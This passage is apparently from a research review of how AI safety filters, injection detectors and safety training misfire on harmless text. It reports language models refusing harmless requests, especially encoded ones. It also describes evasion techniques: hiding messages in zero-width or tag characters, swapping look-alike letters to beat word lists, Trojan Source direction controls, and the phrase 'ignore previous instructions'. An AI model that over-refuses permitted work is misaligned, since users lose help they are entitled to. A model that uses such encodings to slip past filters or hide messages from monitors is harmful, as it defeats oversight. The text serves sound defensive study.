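An invented example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that at one point in a sentence a model gives "the" a probability of 50% and fifty other words 1% each. The perplexity at such points averages about 14 for a writer who follows those probabilities and 100 for one who can never use "the". If one word in five is at a point like this and the rest of the text has a perplexity of 14, the whole lipogram has a perplexity of about 21.

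That is higher than normal, but far below the 1,000 that most GCG prompts exceeded. A filter that only looks for gibberish should therefore pass a well-written lipogram. Stricter filters, such as those Jain and colleagues tested, might flag some lipograms, particularly if the filters used short windows and the writer used strained phrases. A famous lipogram could even score lower than ordinary prose if the model had memorised it.

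All this is inference from how the filters work, and a measurement on real lipograms could prove it wrong. The same reasoning suggests an acrostic would have even less effect, since it restricts only one word per line. A user who asks a chatbot for a story without the letter e makes the request in normal English, so an input filter sees constrained text only if the user pastes some in.

### Invisible characters that do a job

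Other filters look for particular characters instead of averages. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many invisible characters. An attacker can put one inside a forbidden word so that it no longer matches a word list. Unicode also has tag characters, which are invisible copies of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Someone can use them to write an entire English sentence that a reader won't see but a language model may be able to read.

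Most of these characters exist because ordinary writing needs them. Persian, for example, uses the Arabic script, in which most letters join their neighbours. Standard Persian spelling keeps certain parts of a word unjoined without leaving a space, and writers do this with a zero-width non-joiner. The character is common in verbs and plurals, so a page of carefully typed Persian is likely to contain many.

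The opposite character, the zero-width joiner, indicates that neighbouring characters should connect. In Hindi and other languages of South Asia, the two characters control whether neighbouring consonants merge into one shape, appear partly joined or stay separate. Sinhala needs a joiner to write the "Sri" in Sri Lanka properly. Many emoji also depend on joiners. A family emoji is several people with joiners between them, and the rainbow flag is a white flag joined to a rainbow.

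Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers and foreign names inside them run from left to right. Software works out the order automatically and sometimes puts punctuation in the wrong place. For example, the name of the programming language C++ can appear as "++C" at the end of a Hebrew sentence. An invisible left-to-right mark after the plus signs fixes it.

Even the tag characters have a normal use. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by invisible tags that spell a region code, such as "gbsct" for Scotland.

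### What a sanitiser deletes

Some defences remove suspicious characters instead of blocking the message. In the experiment by Dimgba and Williams, a scanner looks for zero-width, tag and other format characters, and sends any reply containing even one to a sanitiser. The sanitiser standardises how accented letters are stored, then deletes the four characters that the experiment used to hide messages and all characters that Unicode classes as format characters.

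The hidden messages encoded each 0 as a zero-width space and each 1 as a zero-width non-joiner, and the sanitiser destroyed every message. But Persian spelling requires the zero-width non-joiner, and the sanitiser's rule does not distinguish between the two uses.

Applied to harmless text, the rule would have these effects:

| Deleted character | Text that uses it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | Persian *nāme-i*, "a letter" | The spelling now reads as *nāmhā-ye*, "names of" |
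| Zero-width joiner | "Sri" in Sinhala | The letters lose their joined form |
| Zero-width joiner | Rainbow flag emoji | A white flag and a separate rainbow |
| Left-to-right mark | "C++" at the end of a Hebrew sentence | May appear as "++C" |
| Tag characters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Three identical black flags |
| Soft hyphen | A long word that may break across lines | The word no longer breaks at that point |
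| End-of-verse sign | The Quran in Arabic | The ornament that encloses the verse number disappears |

The format-character category is too broad to single out invisible characters. It includes the end-of-verse sign in the last row, which is visible, because the sign changes how the digits next to it appear.

A sanitiser's mistakes are also harder to notice than a refusal. A user who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the request, but if a sanitiser strips the zero-width non-joiners from a Persian letter, the user may think the model made spelling mistakes.

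In testing, the scanner flagged all 160 responses with hidden characters and none of the 160 clean ones. A single zero-width character would have triggered it, so none of the clean responses can have contained Persian correctly spelled with a non-joiner, or an emoji with a joiner. The result is no evidence about texts that do. Dimgba and Williams say that removal rules would need testing on legitimate formatting and multilingual text before deployment.

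The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2010 standards already set a narrower rule for domain names. They allow a non-joiner only where it can make a difference, either between two letters that would otherwise join or after the sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel in scripts such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses. A sanitiser with the same rule would keep the non-joiner in *nāme-i*. It would still have removed the non-joiners in Dimgba and Williams's experiment, which came just before a reply's final punctuation and didn't affect its appearance.

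Emoji are even easier to handle because Unicode publishes lists of recommended combinations. A filter could accept the joiners in those combinations and the tags in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, and treat any other run of tag characters as suspicious.

These rules would not stop every hidden message. A sender could encode bits in Persian by including some non-joiners and omitting others. This would leak information slowly, but no rule about single characters could distinguish it from careless spelling, because many people omit non-joiners when typing quickly.

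### Letters that look alike

The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look the same in most typefaces but have different numbers in Unicode. Swapping one for the other gives a computer a different word, though a human reader sees the same one. Fraudsters do this in web addresses, and attackers do it to get past word lists. Dimgba and Williams's sanitiser would not undo the swap, because neither letter is a format character and the standard form it applies keeps the two alphabets distinct.

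A filter that flags any text combining two scripts would flag a Russian sentence containing the word "iPhone". Checking for mixtures within a single word is better but can still cause false alarms. Physicists write Δt, with a Greek letter and a Latin one, for an interval of time, and the normal Japanese word for a T-shirt is Tシャツ. The Unicode Consortium's security guidelines for names and identifiers allow Latin letters alongside Japanese even at a fairly strict level. They limit mixing Latin with Greek or Cyrillic more tightly, since these scripts share many look-alikes.

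The compiler for Rust, a programming language, uses a more selective test. It warns about a second script only if every letter from that script in the program's names could pass for a letter from another script. A single Cyrillic а among Latin names triggers the warning, but a program with many Russian names doesn't, because at least one will contain a letter like ж that doesn't look Latin. The same test could work for chat messages, although very short ones might not contain a distinctive letter.

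### Direction controls in source code

Invisible characters have been a security problem for programmers since at least 2021, when Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson published *Trojan Source*. Besides simple marks, Unicode has stronger direction controls that can reorder a whole stretch of text on screen. Boucher and Anderson showed that an attacker can put these controls in comments and quoted text so that a reviewer sees a different program from the one the compiler reads. For instance, a command that the computer will carry out may appear to be part of a harmless comment.

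A ban on all direction characters would have stopped the attack, but it would also have made it difficult to write software in Hebrew or Arabic. The main tools used narrower measures instead.

On the day of the announcement, Rust's developers released a version that by default rejects code with any of nine direction controls in a comment or quoted text. The nine don't include the simple left-to-right and right-to-left marks. A programmer who needs one of the nine can write it as a visible escape code or switch the check off.

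The developers also counted the likely false alarms beforehand, which is rare in this field. They searched every version of every package ever published in Rust's public library and found the nine controls in only five packages. None was malicious, so every alarm would have been false, but there would have been very few. The count applies to source code, which is mostly in English, and the same nine characters might be much more common in messages from Hebrew and Arabic speakers.

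GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, warns by default only about direction controls that lack a proper ending. Each control that starts a change of direction should have a partner that ends it, and the attack leaves one open so that it affects the code that follows. A programmer who quotes a Hebrew sentence and closes its controls correctly gets no warning, though a stricter setting reports every control.

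The code-hosting site GitHub puts a warning above any file that contains direction controls, but it doesn't block or change the file. A translator who keeps Hebrew text there may see an unnecessary warning.

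## Do trained attack detectors react to a text's form or to its purpose?

The filters described above follow fixed rules about characters and probabilities. A trained classifier learns from examples, so in principle it could learn to tell a cipher puzzle from an attack. But many of these classifiers react to words and layouts common in attacks, and flag harmless text that contains them. Most of the evidence comes from prompt injection detectors, so applying it to poems and puzzles involves some inference.

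### How a classifier learns a shortcut

A guard classifier usually starts as a small language model that has already learned general patterns of language. Its developers collect thousands of texts and label each one as an attack or harmless. The classifier scores each text, and the training software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels.

A classifier trained on texts labeled only as attacks or harmless can use any feature that predicts the label. Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages. The word "ignore" appears in 600 of the attacks, many of which say "ignore previous instructions", and in six of the harmless messages. If a classifier flagged every text containing "ignore", 600 of its 606 alarms would be correct. Training would therefore do little to stop it from flagging a harmless question like "Can I ignore this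 warning?"

Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. A classifier can also learn a shortcut based on format. If every Base64 string in the training data belongs to an attack, the classifier can learn to flag Base64 without decoding it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the condition formally. Let z be the label of a text x, and let φ(x) be a surface feature, such as a particular word. They expect a shortcut when

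I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Taken literally, this can't happen if the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label completely. But a word is much easier to detect than an intention, so training can still settle on the word.

### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, were the first to systematically measure this problem in injection detectors. They built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks.

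To find the words, they ranked every word by how often it appeared in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, with the most frequent word ranked first. They then calculated a difference for each word w:

Δr(w) = rank in harmless text − rank in attacks

A word that ranked 5,000th in harmless text and 50th in attacks would be a strong candidate for a trigger word, with a difference of 4,950. Three people with security expertise and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked by hand that all were harmless.

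They tested several guards on these sentences, on ordinary harmless text and on real attacks:

| Guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each text | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
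| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flagged nearly every NotInject sentence, but they also flagged most ordinary text, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms. ProtectAIv2 more clearly used trigger words as a shortcut. It flagged three times as many NotInject sentences as ordinary texts, and the share it flagged rose from 24% of sentences with one trigger word to 54% of those with three. Li and Liu found that when it processed a question about ignoring a warning in some code, it gave nearly all its weight to the word "ignore".

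LlamaGuard3 flagged only one of the 339 sentences, but it also missed most of the attacks. It is a general filter for harmful content, and many injections contain nothing harmful on the surface.

NotInject includes 42 sentences in a category called "virtual creation" and 84 multilingual ones. Li and Liu report results by number of trigger words but not by category, so their results don't include a separate false alarm rate for creative writing.

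### Removing the shortcut

InjecGuard had the same problem at first. Li and Liu wanted it to recognise attacks in unusual formats, so they added 435 attacks written as Base64, code, tables, web pages and other formats. This raised the share of attacks caught from 70% to 76%, but also raised the false alarm rate on NotInject from 25% to 36%. They added no harmless examples in those formats. A classifier trained this way might learn to treat Base64 itself as suspicious, although Li and Liu didn't test it on harmless Base64.

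To find the shortcuts, Li and Liu gave the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word such as "ignore" can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these sentences to the training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly. When they continued training the old classifier instead, false alarms fell only to 32%.

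The number of added sentences also mattered. With 2,000 of them, false alarms fell to 7%, but the classifier caught only 71% of attacks. With 500, it caught 81% of attacks but flagged 25% of NotInject.

The improvement on real traffic is probably smaller than on NotInject, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject test sentences and the new training sentences from the same instructions. On a separate set of hard negatives from Lakera, the company behind LakeraGuard, false alarms fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

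Many later guards do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. The rate rose from zero to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4 and from 1.8% to 10.6% for IBM's Granite guard. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing. *CourtGuard* (2025) classified 99.09% of the sentences correctly using Phi, a small general-purpose language model.

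Such gains are easy to lose. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one detector to an existing set raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13. NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers can tune their guards to it.

### Harmless text from other sources

A better test uses harmless text that the developers didn't produce. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but still flagged about a third of these prompts. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less. Even at the most favourable settings, the false-positive rate was between 23% and 28%.

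Shire and Kim also added hard negatives to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that resembled the added examples, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. Adding more hard negatives of the same kind did not help.

The study then found that a prompt's surface resemblance to an injection was the main cause of false alarms, wherever the prompt came from. Its source had a smaller, separate effect. This is fairly direct evidence that these detectors react to form. However, the prompts were meant to provoke false alarms, so the rates are not estimates for everyday traffic.

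Formal writing can cause false alarms even when it isn't about security. The simplest of the three detectors, which weighs words by how distinctive they are, flagged 25% of harmless legal texts. This might be because legal language is full of fixed phrases and commands.

Standard tests can hide such problems because they draw training and test examples from the same collections. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) repeatedly trained classifiers on 17 of 18 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. According to *GuardNet* (2026), this showed that standard tests had inflated AUC by up to 8.4 percentage points. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text.

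### Position, trigger words and topic

Shortcuts can also form in the chatbot model itself. Li and colleagues studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected examples) to resist injection. They applied each method to two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and looked for three kinds of shortcut.

To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Both questions were harmless and came from the same test, so a model without a shortcut should have answered both about equally often. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. For Mistral with SecAlign, the figures were 1.1% and 89.6%. The gap was usually smaller on harder science and mathematics questions. With five questions per prompt, the original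 Mistral kept answering at a steady rate, while the version with StruQ answered far fewer from the second question on.

These figures count any response without a recognisable answer, including an empty one, as a refusal. In the Llama prompts, the second question was also in a field that StruQ and SecAlign reserve for data. These defences teach a model not to follow instructions in that field, so ignoring a question there is close to the intended behaviour. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same field, so they are better evidence that position alone matters.

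*The Illusion of Role Separation* describes a related shortcut in models fine-tuned to distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's text. These models often relied on how close a passage was to the start of the prompt. A similar bias could affect someone who pastes a puzzle at the end of a request for help, particularly if the puzzle contains instructions such as "read every third word". That is a guess, because neither study used puzzles.

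The evidence on trigger words is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they say that a single trigger token increased false refusals by up to 50%. Their test compared ordinary harmless prompts with the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words. The largest rise was in LakeraGuard, a separate filter, which flagged 9.1% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of the NotInject sentences. Among the fine-tuned models, the largest increase over the original model was 12.4 percentage points, and Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the NotInject sentences.

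In 2024, Li and Liu found that LakeraGuard flagged only 20% of the same sentences. The difference may be due to changes in LakeraGuard, a commercial service that the company can change at any time.

A more informative experiment removed the trigger words from the NotInject sentences and ran the guards again:

| Guard | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
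| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words caused most of the false alarms from ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard2 but few from the other three guards, which must have reacted to something else. Removing words can also break a sentence, which may make it look suspicious for a different reason.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of topic by measuring how well the fine-tuned models answered exam questions, a subject far from the injection examples in their training. They report accuracy losses of up to 40% in the abstract, but the largest drop in their results for this test is 18.8 percentage points, for Llama 3 with StruQ. The average scores for the three other fine-tuned models match those from the prompts with two questions, so their losses may come from the position of the questions rather than the topic.

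### Matched pairs

Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless examples that look like attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, does this on a large scale. The team described 160 kinds of harmful request to AI agents and had 74 language models write pairs of examples for each, with one harmful request and one harmless request that uses similar words or the same format. A classifier that flagged everything in Base64 would get half of the Base64 examples wrong.

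The team illustrates each kind of request with a pair. Some of them closely resemble the harmless writing discussed here:

| Form | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Decode a hidden instruction and execute it | Decode "Hello World" and display it |
| Unicode codes | Decode the word "hacking" and execute it | Decode "Hello" and display it |
| Web address codes | Explain an attack whose name is partly encoded | Explain why a space becomes %20 |
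| Mixed language | "Ayuda me a crack este password" | "Ayuda me a debug este code" |
| Stray characters in words | Crack a password, with the words disguised | Find the order numbered A7B3D |
| Fictional story | Describe a realistic network break-in for a crime novel | Help with an academic paper on network defence |

A classifier trained on such pairs could still learn shortcuts. Both decoding examples use "execute" in the harmful version and "display" in the harmless one, so a classifier could learn to look for the verb. In the last row, only the harmful request involves fiction. If most of the generated pairs followed that pattern, a classifier could learn to treat fiction as a sign of harm. The team's role-play examples do include a harmless request for a science fiction story, which would work against this.

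The published results imply an overall false-positive rate of about 4.2% for the largest SingGuard model. It caught 98.64% of 29,474 harmful requests, or about 29,070, with a precision of 95.32%, so it must have raised about 1,430 false alarms on the 33,957 harmless requests. The same calculation gives 0.5% for Qwen3Guard, which caught only 48% of the harmful requests.

ProtectAI's detector flagged about 40% of the harmless requests and 53% of the harmful ones, so its alarms were little better than guesses. ProtectAI designed it for English, but the test covers 133 languages, so unfamiliar languages may have caused many of the errors.

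SingGuard did much worse on a smaller test adapted from other researchers' work. Its precision there was 85.76%, which implies it flagged about 375 of 1,120 harmless requests, or 33%. Some of those requests may be borderline, since they come from collections of attacks and seven language models labeled them harmless by majority vote. Still, the increase from 4% to 33% fits Shire and Kim's finding that training on hard negatives helps most with text that resembles the added examples. The SingGuard team also acknowledges that building both the training data and the main test could have inflated its results.

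The 4.2% covers all 160 kinds of request together, so it gives no separate rate for harmless Base64 or mixed-language messages.

### Instructions in comments and documentation

Programmers often write instructions to each other. A code comment may read "Do not edit below this line", and a manual may tell the reader to delete a file or replace a password. Security reports and tutorials also quote real injections to explain them. All of these have the form of an injection, but their purpose is not to take control of an AI system.

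*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured how often a search for suspicious phrases is wrong on such text. The researchers searched a month of discussions and proposed code changes on GitHub for 3,721 phrases. They excluded text by the owners of each project and output from AI review tools, which left 123 matches. When they read these, they found that 116 were false alarms:

| What the flagged text was | Number |
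|---|---|
| Ordinary English, such as "return exactly" or "new instructions" | 53 |
| Security reports and discussions quoting an attack | 29 |
| Tests of software that detects or removes injections | 12 |
| Notices against AI, checklists and games | 22 |

Only seven matches were real injections, a precision of 5.7%. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless texts that the search didn't flag.

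A similar search of the web was right more often. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches as injections, or 49%. Common false alarms included tutorials, source code examples, comments in web page code and documentation blocks. The researchers counted a match as an injection only if it worked as an instruction to an AI system, rather than describing or quoting one. They needed the surrounding text to judge this because the test depends on the text's purpose.

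Both studies searched for fixed phrases, so their error rates don't carry over to trained classifiers. Shire and Kim did test a trained detector, but the problem they report is missed attacks. The detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in code, although it caught nearly all attacks elsewhere. A classifier that has learned to rely on trigger words could make many of the same mistakes as a phrase search, but it could also avoid them by using the rest of the sentence.

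### False alarms on real traffic

Anthropic has published figures for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on real conversations with Claude. A language model writes the classifiers' harmful and harmless training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report a steep fall in false alarms during development, and Cunningham and colleagues report a further fall in 2026:

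| Version | Result on Claude traffic |
|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% refused |
| Improved 2025 version, same subjects | About 1.74% false positives |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| 2026 version | 0.05% flagged |

The prototype's developers had put security first and accepted more refusals than was practical. To reduce refusals, they greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. The training data also included translated, reworded and otherwise altered versions of both harmful and harmless texts, which makes a text's form less useful as a shortcut for the detector.

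The versions are not fully comparable, since they cover different subjects and the 0.38 is an increase over a model that already refused some requests. That increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions. When they chose the thresholds, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, but up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They report no separate figures for ciphers or poems.

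In one respect, the 2025 input classifier is designed to react to form. Its developers trained it to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise an answer so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. They did this because a separate classifier checked Claude's answers without seeing the requests and couldn't have understood answers written this way. A novelist who asks Claude to help invent a secret language for two fictional spies is making a similar request.

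Cunningham and colleagues later replaced this arrangement with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. That makes a ban on codes less necessary, since the classifier can use the request to interpret the answer. But in their first test of it, they reused the standard input classifier without special training, so that classifier may still have tended to block codes.

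## Do language models refuse harmless requests because they are encoded?

A model may refuse a message even when no filter or classifier blocks it. In one experiment, a small open model refused 10 of 100 harmless requests in plain English, and 99 of the same 100 after Cyrillic look-alikes replaced some letters. Other small models reacted less strongly. There is little evidence on larger models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded nearly every harmless message it received in three common ciphers.

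### Tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (2023) introduced one of the standard tests for whether models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, each a single English sentence. One is about killing a Python process, which means stopping a program. The test also has 200 harmful questions that differ by only a few words, such as one about killing a person instead of a process. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

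OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* that a large share of these prompts resemble ordinary requests and rarely cause refusals. Researchers often use a harder subset of about 1,300 prompts instead.

Neither set tests encoded text. For *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues searched both papers and found no mention of encoding, ciphers, Base64, obfuscation or ASCII art.

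### How researchers count refusals

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This worked well for older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more.

A phrase search can also misclassify a helpful reply as a refusal. The list of refusal phrases in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) includes "creativity", "positivity" and "awesome coffee". Software that searched a whole reply for these phrases would count a reply praising a poet's creativity as a refusal.

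Other studies have a language model read each reply. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had two models judge each reply, neither from the company whose model was under test, and counted a refusal only if both agreed. By this method, GPT-5 mini refused 20.9% of the time. Searching the same replies for refusal phrases gave 32.8%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the judges' rate was 11.5% and the phrase search gave 7.0%, because its refusals sounded more conversational.

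Jordan also labelled 100 replies by hand, most of them difficult cases. Where the two judges agreed, they matched Jordan's label 91% of the time. In seven of their eight errors, they had counted an answer as a full or partial refusal, so the published refusal rates may be slightly too high.

### Current refusal rates

In August 2026, Jordan sent prompts from ten public test sets to six models. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused in four of the sets:

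| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | JailbreakBench, harmless half (100) | OR-Bench, hard subset (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 9.0 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Jordan describes the classic test sets as close to saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores barely differ. This is true of XSTest, where 0.4% is a single question, but not of OR-Bench's hard subset. FalseReject, a newer set, caused even more refusals.

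These figures cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. A separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5 and accounted for almost three-quarters of the false alarms on that set.

Current models respond to more than alarming vocabulary. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused, all asking for something usable such as code or instructions, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time.

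### How safety training causes false refusals

*UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared XSTest scores before and after ordinary safety fine-tuning. A higher score means fewer false refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 96.4 to 80.0, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 93.6 to 90.8.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, suggest why this can happen even when every training example is labeled correctly. They examined gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's internal numbers during training. In Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, harmful examples mostly pushed the same way, so their effects added up. Harmless examples pushed in more scattered directions.

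For a harmless request that looks risky, Chen and colleagues define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

One small training step on harmful examples changes this by approximately

change in m ≈ step size × (g_refusal − g_answer) · g_harmful

Here g_refusal is the gradient for training the model to refuse this request, g_answer is the gradient for training it to answer, and g_harmful is the combined gradient of the harmful examples. The dot product measures how closely two gradients align. In the measurements, g_harmful aligned more with g_refusal than with g_answer, so training the model to refuse harmful requests also made it more likely to refuse harmless ones that resembled them.

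The same could happen with ciphers if most of the encoded text in a model's safety training came from attacks. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Defences added after training can also increase false refusals, and ordinary tasks may not reveal the increase. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) compared two defences that alter the prompt, testing them on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in many words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave responsibly, while RPO adds text that a program has optimised to resist attacks.

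| Defence | Refusals on science, maths and coding tasks | Refusals on harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 0.9% | 20.6% |
| RPO | 0.2% | 28.3% |

Both defences appear to have little effect on ordinary tasks, but they raised the refusal rate on XSTest by about 8 and 16 percentage points. The effect depends on the model. On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, RPO doubled the rate to 58%, while Self-Reminder left it almost unchanged.

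### Harmless requests in look-alike letters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether encoding has a similar effect. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The requests came from JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, such as defamation.

Each model received the requests in three forms:

- **Plain:** the original English, with nothing added.
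- **Template only:** the original English after a sentence announcing that the request is encoded, which was untrue.
- **Encoded:** the same announcement, followed by text in which Cyrillic look-alikes replaced 21 of the Latin letters wherever they occurred.

*PowerBench* (2026) notes that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would therefore not show whether a model was reacting to harm, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

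Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones when they were written in plain English. When their letters were replaced with look-alikes, it refused 99% of both.

| Model | Harmful refused: plain | Harmful refused: encoded | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: encoded | Gap: plain | Gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
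| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

A conventional attack test would send only the harmful requests. On encoded text, the four models would then have similar refusal rates, from 0.91 to 0.99, and Llama would score best. The models differed much more on the harmless requests. Qwen answered most of these, and its refusal rate was 0.61 lower than on the harmful ones, while Llama refused nearly all requests of both kinds.

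Mistral refused few requests in plain English but most requests of both kinds once they were encoded, so heavy safety training isn't necessary for this effect. Its gap shrank by only 0.09, which could be chance with 100 requests of each kind.

The models could usually read the altered letters. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the decoded text, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful requests. They did about as well on the harmless ones, except for Tülu, which decoded 78% of them, compared with 88% of the harmful ones.

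However, the judge model also counted replies as refusals if they merely repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other language models checked a sample of 200 replies, and their labels imply that such replies made up 63% or 49% of all counted refusals, depending on the model. The user gets no help either way, but a model that repeats a request may be confused rather than cautious.

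Removing the repetitions barely changed the harm gaps for look-alike letters. Llama repeated about 26 of the harmless requests, and nearly all of its other 74 replies still counted as refusals.

### Announcing a code can be enough

The template-only condition separates the effect of the announcement from the effect of the letters. Zhang and colleagues ran it in a separate experiment, so the plain and encoded figures differ slightly from those above.

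| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: template only | Harmless refused: encoded | Gap: plain | Gap: template only | Gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

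Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in readable English because of a one-sentence announcement placed before them. The announcement accounts for 0.67 of the 0.84 drop in Llama's gap and for most of the drop in Tülu's. It had almost no effect on Qwen, which responded to the encoded letters instead.

Mistral's gap grew with the announcement because it refused many more harmful requests and only a few more harmless ones. The altered letters then reduced the gap.

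A puzzle maker normally tells the reader that a message is in code. If Llama treated puzzles as it treated these requests, saying so could cause more refusals than the cipher. But a real puzzle request would probably also give a reason, such as a treasure hunt for a child's birthday, and Zhang and colleagues' template gave none.

### Why bold letters gave different results

Zhang and colleagues also tried a bold alphabet that Unicode provides for mathematics. Many people use it for decorative text on social media.

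| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not meaningful |

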